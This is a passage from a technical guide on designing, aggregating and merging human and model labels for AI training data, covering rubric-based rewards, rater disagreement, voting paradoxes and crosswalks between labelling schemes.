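A record should also identify the version of the scheme. For example, one part of DICES has 16 safety questions and the other has 24. In both, a single yes makes the overall label "unsafe", so raters answering 24 questions had eight more chances to give one. Anyone who combined the two parts without accounting for this might conclude that the conversations in the 24-question part were less safe. The same can happen when a team revises its guidelines halfway through a project. Recording the version also makes it much easier to convert the old labels, because the team can tell which ones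 they are.

PluriHarms also gives a reason to record which rater gave each label, even when nothing else is known about the raters. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of 50 others. On a 100-point scale, the predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when the model saw the average ratings of all participants instead. Some of this improvement may come from learning how strict each person is. Demographic and psychological traits, by contrast, had explained very little.

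### A record for one judgement

A complete record of A's judgement of the deposit conversation might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Why keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Full text, including earlier turns | Someone can relabel it later |
| Responses | Both texts, the models that wrote them, order on screen | Shows effects of position or model |
| Scheme version | Version 3, with each question marked prescriptive or descriptive | Prevents mixing of different definitions |
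| Rater | Random code | Links A's judgements to one another |
| Legal matter? | Yes, under the rule on housing disputes | Separates agreement on labels from agreement on rules |
| User in distress? | Yes, under the rule on lost sleep | Same |
| Main need | Practical steps | Shows how A read the request |
| Acceptable? Good? | First response: yes, yes. Second: yes, no | Records the response set |
| Preference | First response, much better | Supplies the training pair |
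| Reason | "She needs to know how to get her money back." | Helps to explain the choice |
| Does not fit, cannot tell | Neither used | Shows gaps in the scheme or context |
| Time and repeat | 95 seconds, first showing | Helps to detect slips and fatigue |

B's record would have the same answers about the legal matter and the distress, but different ones for the main need, the second threshold, the preference and the reason.

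Such detailed records also put raters' privacy at risk. A long series of judgements about religion, health or politics can reveal a lot about a rater, and background information can identify her. Five background questions with four possible answers each allow 1,024 combinations, so in a pool of 100 raters, many would have a combination that nobody else shares. Chua and colleagues' sample of 20 includes several ethnic groups and occupations with a single member. They publish only totals for each category and keep registration details separate from the research data. Free-text reasons can also identify people, for example if rater A writes that her landlord in a small town once did the same thing.

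Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, checked the data for personal details and prohibited attempts to identify participants, but acknowledge that risks remain because the conversations are sensitive. Li and colleagues warn that others could use findings like theirs to profile or stereotype people. A team can lower the risk by collecting only the background information it plans to use and by giving age groups instead of exact ages. It can store the list linking codes to names separately and let only a few people access it. Before sharing the data, it can merge rare combinations of traits, remove exact times, read the written reasons, and assign new codes so that nobody can match raters across releases. The user who wrote about her deposit needs protection too, and the team should remove her name, her landlord's name and the address before any rater sees the conversation.

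## Writing and applying rubrics that raters read differently

The separate questions on the deposit form are mostly about the conversation, while a rubric's criteria are about the response. Developers now use rubric scores to train models, so when two raters read a criterion differently, their disagreement can affect what a model learns to write.

### From criteria to a training reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A second model then judged which criteria a response met. In one version, the reward is the weighted sum of the answers, divided by the total weight:

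r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight, which is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose numerical weights. The model in training writes 16 responses to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

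*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes two ways developers use rubric-based rewards. A rubric can reward sound reasoning as well as the right result on tasks with a checkable answer, and it supplies the whole reward on tasks without one.

Gunjal and colleagues compared human and generated criteria on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 with criteria written by physicians. They trained a small model on about 3,500 of these conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

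| Source of the training reward | Test score |
|---|---|
| Rating out of 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating out of 10, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The paper claims that even the weakest rubric method significantly beat comparison with a reference answer, but the gap is only 0.3 points. The 1.1-point gap between the physicians' rubrics and the best generated ones may not be meaningful either, since the paper gives no margins of error for these scores.

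Generated criteria did much worse in *RubricBench* (2026). Two people who used rubrics to judge 100 pairs of responses picked the benchmark's preferred response 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics generated by Gemini (chance is 50%). The two results may be compatible, because a rubric too crude to settle a close comparison could still improve a model over thousands of prompts. RubricBench's human rubrics may also reflect the same idea of a good response as its answer key, which would give them an advantage.

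### Which criteria belong, what they mean and how much they weigh

Suppose rater A writes a deposit rubric with three criteria. The response explains how to recover the deposit (essential), responds to the user's distress (important) and tells her to keep copies (optional). The practical response meets the first and third, and the sympathetic response meets only the second. Another rater could change the scores in three ways:

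| Rubric | Practical response | Sympathetic response |
|---|---|---|
| As A wrote it | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Without the distress criterion | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Practical help counts as responding to distress | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Distress is essential, the deposit only important | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical response gets a full score whether a rater removes the distress criterion or reads it generously. The total doesn't show which she did, but her answers to each criterion do.

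Narrower wording in a rubric settles a disagreement about meaning only if raters sort responses the same way when they use it. One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics requires the response to recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate in the first four hours, which leaves little to interpret. The same rubric has a pitfall headed "Avoid Overcorrection Risk", whose description begins "Does not mention the risks". A judge could answer yes because the response avoids the pitfall or because it falls into it. A yes adds to the score under the formula, so a judge who takes the second reading rewards the omission. Gunjal and colleagues say they word pitfalls so that a yes is good, but this example doesn't follow that rule.

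Weights made little difference in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. The test score was 38.8% without the importance labels and 37.2% with the full rubric. But these scores are averages over 1,000 medical prompts, and weights can matter much more for a single prompt, as they do for the deposit pair.

### Criteria from the public

When developers ask the public for criteria, people often disagree about which ones to include. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for gathering principles on an online platform and training a model to follow them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) notes that participants in that project proposed both that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations and that developers should not train AI on "the principles of DEI".

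In 2025, OpenAI asked over 1,000 people about the model behavior set out in its Model Spec. Some disagreements pointed to unclear wording. OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes that resulted, postponed others and rejected some on principle or because they weren't feasible.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), another OpenAI project, collected criteria for individual prompts from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four responses to a prompt, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts with about 15 criteria each.

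One CoVal prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the response to include relevant Islamic context, while others wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The full version of CoVal keeps both criteria. The core version keeps at most four compatible criteria with high average ratings. For this prompt, it requires the response to mention effects on gender equality and drops a criterion that would have limited the response to the advantages the user asked about. A response that answers only the question therefore loses a quarter of the score.

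Average ratings can also hide disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, the average is 0, the same as for a criterion nobody cares about. The full version's scoring rule multiplies the average rating by the fourth root of the number of raters, so a criterion that 16 people rate 5 contributes 5 × 2 = 10 to the score. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10, and that nobody else saw, also contributes 10 × 1 = 10.

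Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 prompts with 982 people, some of them new to the project. The response with the higher score won slightly more than 60% of individual comparisons. The full version ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking, and the core version 76%, so dropping the conflicting criteria did not measurably reduce agreement with the crowd. But all the responses in this test were either the crowd's earlier favorite or rewrites of it, so they may not have differed much on the points where the criteria conflict.

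### How often raters disagree about whether a criterion is met

Expert raters disagree fairly often, even on criteria that other experts wrote. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 yes/no judgements by 186 physicians, who applied 34 criteria to model responses. Most cases had two physicians, and 22.5% of cases had a disagreement. The physicians said yes 77% of the time, so two of them would agree by chance about 65% of the time. If every case had exactly two physicians, kappa would be about 0.36. Borgohain and Mariathas report that HealthBench's own paper puts agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%. The figures probably differ because that paper uses a different calculation.

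The criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in answers and the physician explained 2.4%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. The 2.4% measures only how readily each physician says yes, so it can be small even if physicians interpret the criteria differently. Two physicians who pass equally many responses for different reasons add nothing to it. Their disagreements are part of the unexplained variation, and they can't be separated from accidental errors because each physician judged a case only once.

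Rewriting the few worst criteria probably wouldn't have helped much, since differences between criteria explained at most 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Missing context and ambiguous phrasing in the prompts had a clearer effect. Physicians had separately tagged prompts with these problems, and the odds of disagreement on them were 2.55 times as high as on prompts without uncertainty. Prompts with only genuine medical uncertainty showed no increase. A team can therefore avoid some disagreements by choosing conversations that contain the facts a rater needs, although these problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

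He et al. compare written rules for AI to statutes, which a judge can interpret narrowly by their words or broadly by their purpose. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and had five open models judge whether responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the models gave differing judgments in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they did so in over 85%. That rule is hard to apply to a response such as a pasta recipe, which expresses no wish either to benefit humanity or to harm it.

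Requiring all five models to agree is a strict test, so random errors could explain some of these failures, but they are unlikely to explain a rate of 85%. He et al. also told all five models to use the same interpretive strategy, such as reading the rule narrowly. This usually increased agreement on the five most disputed rules, but greater agreement doesn't show that the chosen reading is the one the rule's author intended.

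Raters also read long specifications differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. Three models then judged whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of them as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42.

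Claude 4 Sonnet was the strictest judge, but strictness can't explain all of the disagreement. If Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 had differed only in strictness, they would have disagreed on 12.6% of responses, the gap between their totals, but they disagreed on 32.5%. If this figure compares flagged with unflagged responses, Claude 4 Sonnet alone flagged about 22.5% of responses, and o3 alone flagged about 10%, which is roughly 500 responses. Some of those 500 may be mistakes, but the researchers attribute most disagreements to different interpretations of the specification.

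In one example, a parent asks for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response outlines other topics. o3 judged the response acceptable because it contains nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories violates the requirement of factual accuracy. The requests were designed to be difficult, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary ones.

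### Voting on criteria or on verdicts

Even when raters understand the criteria the same way, the result can depend on what the team counts, for example when a response passes only if it is both accurate and considerate.

| Rater | Accurate? | Considerate? | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the team takes a majority on each criterion, the response passes. If it takes a majority of the raters' overall verdicts, the response fails, although every rater has applied the rule correctly. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) discusses this problem, known as the doctrinal paradox or discursive dilemma. It also discusses a theorem List and Pettit proved in 2002, which shows that no voting rule can accept every consistent combination of individual answers, give all raters equal influence,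 treat every question in the same way and always produce complete and consistent group answers.

The paradox need not be rare. Suppose half of all raters would say yes to both criteria, a fifth only to "accurate", a fifth only to "considerate" and a tenth to neither. With three independent raters, the pattern in the table occurs for 6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 12% of responses. As a result, 62% of responses pass when raters vote on criteria, compared with 50% when they vote on verdicts.

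The pattern can't occur if the raters differ only in strictness, because the majority would then match the middle rater on each criterion and on the verdict.

A team that has decided to judge responses on accuracy and considerateness should have raters vote on each criterion and derive the verdict from those votes. A team that wants to know how many users a response would satisfy should count the raters' overall verdicts, and here only one rater in three is satisfied. Either team should store every rater's answer to every criterion so that it can calculate both results. It may also want to ask raters for a separate overall verdict. If a rater says yes to both criteria but still rejects the response, the rubric may lack a criterion that matters to her.

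*VABench* (2026), a benchmark for spatial intelligence, kept three annotators' votes on nine criteria, so the results could be recalculated with one, two or all three yes votes required. Depending on the number required, a system's average score across the criteria changed by up to 6.25 points.

The order of operations also affects rewards. With equal weights, the three raters' scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.67. Averaging the answers to each criterion first also gives 0.67. Taking the majority answer to each criterion first gives 1.0, so the model receives full reward for a response that two of the three raters would reject.

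### Revising "handles sensitive topics with care"

A team can find out how raters understand a criterion by piloting it. Suppose raters A and B apply "handles sensitive topics with care" to 60 responses and write a short reason for each judgment. Both say yes to 24 and no to 12, only A says yes to 14, and only B says yes to 10. They agree on 60% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.17.

The form should also record how long each judgement takes. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three annotators made 2,100 scoring decisions for an educational assessment. They disagreed on 10%, and those decisions took noticeably longer. A slow judgement may therefore indicate a doubtful item even when the raters agree.

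Next, the team collects the 24 split items and reads the reasons:

| Reason for the split (invented figures) | Items | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| "Care" means sound advice to A and kindness to B | 15 | Split the criterion |
| One rater doesn't consider the topic sensitive | 5 | State when each criterion applies |
| The raters disagree about how much sympathy is enough | 3 | Define by cases |
| Slip | 1 | None |

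For the 15 items, better definitions of "care" would not help, because the criterion asks two questions and has room for one answer. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in a scheme for persuasive sentences, where "This runs 10× faster and feels intuitive" fits two categories but can have only one label. Here the team can write two criteria:

- The response gives correct advice and mentions any deadline or serious risk.
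- If the user has expressed distress, the response acknowledges it.

Neither uses the word "sensitive", and the second states when it applies, so the new wording also deals with the five items where that word caused the split.

The next three items need borderline examples. The guidelines might say that "It's no wonder you can't sleep with this hanging over you" acknowledges distress but a bare "Sorry to hear that" doesn't. OpenAI uses short notes of this kind when it tests compliance with its Model Spec. One says that an ideal response is a single haiku and that anything else fails. OpenAI found that the notes made grading more accurate, even though the specification should in principle be enough.

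Borderline examples help when raters disagree about a cut-off, but raters may also disagree about what counts at all. People who judged generated videos for *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) could differ over how dark a room must be before the lights count as off, and over which visual flaws were serious enough to fail a video. A team can settle the question about darkness with example frames, but it has to list the flaws that matter. Adding a numeric threshold to a criterion isn't always enough to prevent disagreement. In *Autorubric* (2026), disagreement was 36.7% on criteria with quantitative thresholds and 21.5% on criteria about whether a response mentions something, although the first figure comes from only 30 judgements.

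Some criteria are better left open. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) includes a criterion that a Kasavu saree, a garment from Kerala in India, must not have "heavy embellishment". Agreement on it was only 0.58 because annotators had different ideas of "heavy". The researchers could pick a limit, but they would be deciding a question of taste for the people who wear the garment. The deposit project's team might likewise ask "Is the tone right for this user?" as a descriptive question and keep the spread of answers, without making it a condition for passing.

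Finally, the team tests the new criteria on fresh responses. Reusing the 24 split items would make any new wording look better than it is, because most splits caused by slips would disappear on a second attempt anyway. The team should randomly assign the old wording to half of the fresh responses, in case the fresh responses are easier than the pilot batch. If agreement rises from 60% to 75%, the difference could still be due to chance with 60 responses for each wording, but that would be unlikely with 100 for each.

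### Agreement on an easier question

Suppose the team had replaced the original criterion with "includes a helpline number or advises the user to see a professional". Raters would almost always agree, because they would only have to look for a number or a referral. But they could pass a cold, unhelpful reply and fail a kind, accurate one. Agreement rises because raters are answering an easier question than the one the team cares about, a problem we can call criterion substitution. If the criterion is used as a training reward, the model may learn to add a helpline number to every reply, including the one about the deposit.

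An attempt by He et al. to rewrite rules automatically shows how easily this can happen. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged conversations under each wording using 12 interpretive strategies. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if all 12 verdicts agree, 0.41 if one differs and 1 if they split evenly. For a rule about torture and cruelty, average entropy on 5,000 held-out conversations fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

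The original rule says that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revised one says that it must not "promote or condone" it. The pasta recipe clearly satisfies the revised rule, but whether it satisfies the original is debatable. Three of the five rewritten rules changed like this, from a requirement to a prohibition. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, so asking reviewers whether two versions mean the same may not catch such changes. He et al. acknowledge that meanings can shift and that consistent judgements don't necessarily match what the rule's author intended.

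Agreement can also rise without a gain in accuracy. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the rubric clauses on which five model judges disagreed most, without using human labels. As a control, the model edited the same number of other clauses in the same way. On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised Krippendorff's alpha among the judges from 0.577 to about 0.646, but their agreement with human experts didn't measurably change. Editing the other clauses had little effect on alpha. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved by the study's preset standard. The study doesn't show that the judges had switched to an easier question, but a team that looked only at agreement among the judges on the summaries would have thought the rubric had improved.

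To catch criterion substitution, a team needs a standard other than agreement between raters. It can ask people who haven't seen the rubric, such as experienced advice workers, whether each fresh response looked after the user well. Suppose A and B agree on 97 of 100 responses under the helpline wording, but only 55 of those shared verdicts match the advice workers'. Under the two new criteria, A and B agree on only 80 responses, but 70 of those verdicts match, so the second wording is better.

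The team can also plant a few test responses, such as a curt refusal with a helpline number and a warm, accurate reply without one. If raters pass the refusal and fail the reply, the rubric's wording needs another revision, even if the raters agree with each other.

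## Merging labels from incompatible schemes

Better criteria improve future labels, but many teams also inherit old ones. Suppose one group of raters has marked 10,000 conversations as "sensitive" or not in A's sense, and another has marked 10,000 different conversations in B's sense. If the team pools the two files, "sensitive" will mean a legal matter in half the records and distress in the other half.

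### Building a crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that pairs each category of one scheme with each category of the other and records how they relate. Two categories can be equal, one can contain the other, they can be disjoint, or they can partly overlap, so that each holds items the other leaves out. A team can draft the table from the two sets of guidelines and then check it on conversations that carry both labels. The earlier batch of 100 gives these counts for A, B and the strict rater C:

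| Pair of categories (invented figures) | In both | Only in first | Only in second | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "sensitive", B "sensitive" | 20 | 30 | 10 | Partly overlapping |
| A "sensitive", B "not sensitive" | 30 | 20 | 40 | Partly overlapping |
| A "not sensitive", B "sensitive" | 10 | 40 | 20 | Partly overlapping |
| A "not sensitive", B "not sensitive" | 40 | 10 | 30 | Partly overlapping |
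| A "sensitive", C "sensitive" | 10 | 40 | 0 | First contains second |
| A "sensitive", C "not sensitive" | 40 | 10 | 50 | Partly overlapping |
| A "not sensitive", C "sensitive" | 0 | 50 | 10 | Disjoint |
| A "not sensitive", C "not sensitive" | 50 | 0 | 40 | Second contains first |

Real counts are rarely exactly zero, because raters slip, so two or three strays in 100 don't turn containment into partial overlap.

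### Three merging rules

Researchers who work with street photographs have had to merge many schemes, because the datasets that label every pixel of an image seldom use the same classes. Liu, Ge and colleagues (2022) combined six such datasets for a competition, with three rules:

- If two classes are equal, keep one.
- If one class contains another, keep the smaller class and replace the larger one with what is left of it.
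- If two classes partly overlap, replace them with three, one for the shared part and one for each remainder.

The rules reduced the six datasets' 341 classes to 194. They also split one dataset's "rider" class into the motorcyclist, bicyclist and other rider classes used in another.

The third rule matters most for schemes that don't nest. *Knowledge Distillation for Semantic Segmentation* (Backhaus, Luettel and Maehlisch, 2025) describes three driving datasets. One groups buses with heavy trucks, another groups heavy trucks with pickups, and the third groups pickups with cars. The rules split these classes into buses, heavy trucks, pickups and cars. Merging every overlapping class instead would combine all four into "vehicle".

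Applying the rules to A's and B's labels gives the four cells of the common refinement: legal and distressed, legal only, distressed only, and neither. The team can then recover an old scheme's label by adding up the probabilities a model gives to the relevant cells. Liu and colleagues describe this as a sum, but their formula also divides by the number of parts, which can change the answer. Suppose a model gives 0.2 to each of three kinds of rider and 0.4 to "pedestrian". The probabilities for "rider" sum to 0.6, making it the more likely label. Dividing by three lowers its score to 0.2, so the answer changes to "pedestrian" only because another dataset split riders more finely.

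### Old records as partial labels

The merged scheme has four cells, but no old record identifies one of them:

| Old record | Cells it allows |
|---|---|
| A "sensitive" | Legal and distressed, calm legal |
| A "not sensitive" | Distressed only, neither |
| B "sensitive" | Legal and distressed, distressed only |
| B "not sensitive" | Calm legal, neither |

Each record is now a partial label. Meletis and Dubbelman (2023), in *Training Semantic Segmentation on Heterogeneous Datasets*, define a partial label as a set of candidate labels of which at most one is correct. They want to train on old datasets without relabeling them, because labeling every pixel of one detailed street scene can take 90 minutes.

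A model can learn from partial labels if training rewards it for the total probability it gives to the candidates. The quantity to minimize is

loss = −log(sum of the candidates' probabilities)

Suppose a model reads a conversation that A marked "sensitive". It gives 0.30 to "legal and distressed", 0.15 to "calm legal", 0.45 to "distressed only" and 0.10 to "neither". A's label is consistent with the first two cells, so the loss is −log(0.30 + 0.15), or about 0.80. Training moves probability from the last two cells to the first two but does not affect how the model divides it between those two.

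In *Collective Learning From Diverse Datasets for Entity Typing in the Wild*, Abhishek, Azad and colleagues (2018) train a model to sort names in text into types such as athlete or city. They use a bolder rule, which treats the most likely candidate label as correct during training. Here that would be "legal and distressed". They argue that this works because other examples have only one candidate, and the model learns the fine labels from those. A's and B's records include no such examples, so an early wrong guess could reinforce itself. Merging A and C is easier because some of their records have only one candidate. C's "sensitive" records all belong to the grave legal cell and A's "not sensitive" records all belong to the non-legal one, so the model can learn both ends of the scale from them.

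Backhaus and colleagues fill in the missing detail before the final training. They train a first model on one dataset, use it to label images from the other datasets in the first dataset's classes, and assign zero probability to every class the old label rules out. They then train a second model on all the images. In the example above, the first model alone would predict "distressed only". With A's mark as a constraint, it predicts "legal and distressed", with a rescaled probability of 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67.

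The scores below are for the method with and without the old labels. They measure how well predicted regions overlap the true ones, averaged over classes.

| Model and test images | First model | Second model, old labels ignored | Second model, old labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, Cityscapes | 73.4% | 76.8% | 78.3% |
| Large, WildDash | 56.9% | 56.5% | 66.5% |
| Smaller, Cityscapes | 73.6% | 73.0% | 75.5% |
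| Smaller, WildDash | 54.5% | 51.9% | 61.0% |

The gain was largest on WildDash, a collection of difficult driving scenes that Backhaus and colleagues kept out of training. When they started from a dataset with 66 classes instead, the score on that dataset didn't improve (52.9% before and 52.7% after). They suggest that their mapping may have been imprecise with so many classes, or that the dataset was already large and varied. The old labels helped only after the researchers had mapped them by hand and checked the mappings against sample images.

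### Why some conversations need both labels

The team can't fill in the crosswalk from A's and B's old files alone. If 50 of every 100 conversations in A's file are labeled "sensitive" and 30 of every 100 in B's are, the overlap could be anything from 0 in every 100, where the categories are disjoint, to 30, where A's category contains B's. The totals would be the same in every case, so the team needs either conversations labeled under both schemes or somebody who understands both schemes to read the files.

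In *TransPOS*, Li, Bankole-Hameed and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model could translate tags from one tagset to another without training on any text tagged in both. They used two collections of tweets in which every word has a part-of-speech tag, such as noun or verb, with a different tagset for each collection. They kept the 210 tweets that appear in both collections for the test.

| Method | Accuracy, first tagset | Accuracy, second tagset |
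|---|---|---|
| Fixed table from one tag to the other | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Model trained only on text with the target tags | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Translation model, given the other tag as well | 94.3% | 95.0% |

The researchers chose the fixed table that scored best on the test tweets, so no better table of that kind exists for those tweets. It still did worse than a model that did not use the other tags. Those tags did not improve the translation model either. The researchers explain that a model trained on some texts with the first tags and others with the second can learn how each set relates to the text, but nothing more about how the two sets relate to each other. They conclude that extra accuracy requires shared examples or information about what the labels mean. The mappings of Backhaus and colleagues supplied information about what the labels mean.

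An automatic comparison can suggest candidate matches for a crosswalk. Fu (2024), in *Automatic Alignment of Discourse Relations of Different Discourse Annotation Frameworks*, uses a model to learn a vector for each label in two schemes, then measures how similar the vectors are. The method requires no text labeled under both schemes. But this similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two labels contains the other.

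The number of double-labeled conversations to collect depends on the rarest cell that matters. A random sample of 100 will usually include between 4 and 16 conversations from a cell that holds 10% of them. For a cell that holds 1%, there is a 37% chance that the sample will include none, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 conversations.

### Where crosswalks failed

Raters can use labels differently even when the written definitions match. In *Label Unification for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Cybersecurity NER*, Jalocha, Schmidt and Michelsen (2025) merged four datasets of cyberattack reports in which people had marked names. They mapped the original labels to four broad ones, "organization", "system", "vulnerability" and "malware", and trained a model on the combined data, expecting the extra data to help.

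| Test dataset | Trained on that dataset only | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| DNRTI | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| AttackER | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| APTNER | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| CyNER | 0.73 | 0.67 |

When the researchers compared the model's errors with the data, they found several conflicts that they could not see from the label definitions. CyNER's raters labeled the code names of hacker groups as "malware", while the team had mapped AttackER's label for such groups to "organization". AttackER's raters marked general phrases such as "the malware", while CyNER's mostly marked only proper names. DNRTI's label "Tool" covers malware families as well as ordinary software like PowerShell and Word, so no single broad label fits it. Two of the datasets contain the same sentence, but one labels "malicious attachments" as malware and "spear-phishing" as a vulnerability, while the other leaves both unmarked.

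Jalocha and colleagues acknowledge that other effects of training may have contributed to the lower scores. They also tried a model with a shared core and a separate output for each dataset's original labels. It scored within 0.03 of models trained on one dataset each, so keeping the schemes separate avoided most of the harm but brought no consistent benefit. They write that a few more sentences or examples for each label in the original papers would have made merging the labels considerably easier.

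Even experts who compare the same manuals can draw up different crosswalks. In *How compatible are our discourse annotation frameworks?*, Demberg, Torabi Asr and Scholman (2017) checked three published crosswalks between two schemes for discourse relations, which are links between passages such as cause or contrast. Annotators had applied both schemes to the same newspaper articles, and the researchers matched 5,141 relations across the two sets of labels. One crosswalk mapped the first scheme's "comparison" label to "conjunction" in the second, and another mapped it to "contrast". Each was partly right, since annotators using the second scheme had labeled 24 of 87 cases as conjunction and 52 as contrast.

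Labels with the same name can also differ in meaning. Both schemes have a label "list", but the second scheme's guidelines require the text to announce the list first. Among relations with a linking word, the first scheme has 377 lists, of which the second scheme's annotators labeled 303 as conjunctions and only 47 as lists. Those 47 are nearly all of the second scheme's 51 lists, so in practice the first "list" almost contains the second. A team could learn this only from the double-labeled text.

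The two sets of labels corresponded fairly well when a word such as "if" or "because" marked the relation. Without such a word, Demberg and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of the reasons in the second scheme had one of the expected causal labels in the first. Many had a vague label for additional detail instead. Annotators using the first scheme label what the writer intended, while those using the second insert a linking word where they can, which pushes them toward a more specific relation. The two sets agreed hardly more often than chance on whether "but" marks a contrast or a concession. Refining the merged scheme to preserve a distinction adds only noise if neither scheme's raters can draw it reliably.

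### Two lists of harmful content

Safety datasets present the same difficulty. OpenAI's moderation tool and Meta's Llama Guard 3, a model that screens conversations, both come with published lists of harmful content. Four lines of a crosswalk between the 2024 versions might read:

| OpenAI | Llama Guard 3 | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Hate based on race, religion and similar traits | Hate that demeans people for such traits | Nearly equal |
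| Self-harm: encouragement, depiction, intent, instructions | Suicide and self-harm: enabling, encouraging or endorsing it | First contains second |
| Violence: depictions of death, violence or injury | Violent crimes: enabling, encouraging or endorsing them | Partly overlapping |
| No counterpart | Intellectual property | Only in second |

Meta's and OpenAI's violence categories overlap, but neither contains the other. A battle scene in a novel depicts death without helping anyone commit a crime, and a plan for a kidnapping can enable a violent crime without describing any injury. Under the third merging rule, the team would create one class for depictions that also encourage or enable a crime, another for other depictions, and a third for help that depicts nothing violent. The kidnapping plan would fall under OpenAI's separate category for advice on wrongdoing, so Meta's one category overlaps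 with at least two of OpenAI's.

A team that mapped "violence" to "violent crimes" because the names are similar would train its filter to block war novels. The table is based only on definitions. Given the failures above, a team should probably label a few hundred messages under both lists before relying on the table.

### Voting on which items belong together

Instead of merging categories by rule, a team can look for a compromise among its raters. After a free sort, the raters share no label names, so the team can only ask, for each pair of conversations, whether most raters put them together. The majority answers for different pairs can contradict each other. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) studies which properties of the raters' groupings such votes preserve.

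Suppose three raters group a calm question about a lease (a), the deposit conversation (b) and a message about loneliness (c). One sorts by law and puts a with b. Another sorts by distress and puts b with c. The third regards all three as personal troubles and puts them together. By a majority of two to one, a belongs with b and b belongs with c, but a doesn't belong with c, so no set of categories fits the result.

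Endriss and Grandi prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a rule that decides each pair separately can always avoid such contradictions only if it requires a fixed set of raters to all agree. The result is the common refinement if that set includes every rater, or a single rater's own scheme if it includes only that rater.

The usual way around the contradiction is to judge whole partitions. The median partition is the one with the fewest mismatched pairs, added up over all the raters' partitions. *Parallel Algorithms for Median Consensus Clustering in Complex Networks* (2024) uses the same count doubled and calls it the Mirkin distance. For the three conversations, the totals are:

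| Candidate | Mismatches with the three raters | Total |
|---|---|---|
| a and b together, c apart | 0 + 2 + 2 | 4 |
| b and c together, a apart | 2 + 0 + 2 | 4 |
| All together | 2 + 2 + 0 | 4 |
| All apart | 1 + 1 + 3 | 5 |
| a and c together, b apart | 2 + 2 + 2 | 6 |

Each rater's own partition ties for the median. Schemes A and B likewise tie with their common refinement, so the median is easy to compute for two schemes but doesn't help merge them.

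With three or more partitions, it becomes hard to compute the one with the lowest total disagreement. Checking every candidate is impractical, since even twenty items have about 52 trillion possible partitions. Bonizzoni, Della Vedova and Dondi (2009), in *A PTAS for the Minimum Consensus Clustering Problem*, note that with three partitions no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the minimum total in every case, unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. One fast method guarantees a total no more than 1.5 times the minimum. The problem stays hard even when every partition has only two groups, according to *A Note on Clustering Aggregation for Binary Clusterings* (2018).

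For a few simple schemes, the computation is small. Conversations that no rater separates can stay together without raising the total, so a computer only has to choose which cells of the common refinement to merge. Three yes/no schemes produce at most eight cells, and eight cells can be grouped in 4,140 ways.

The greater danger is that the median can remove a distinction that only a minority of raters make. If three raters sort by law and two sort by distress, the median under the mismatch count is exactly the legal scheme, because the three outvote the two on every pair. The distinction between calm and distressed users disappears. *A Flexible Iterative Framework for Consensus Clustering* (2014) raises the objection that one very bad partition could pull the result away from four identical good ones, but the mismatch count prevents this for the same reason.

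### Bargaining over a common scheme

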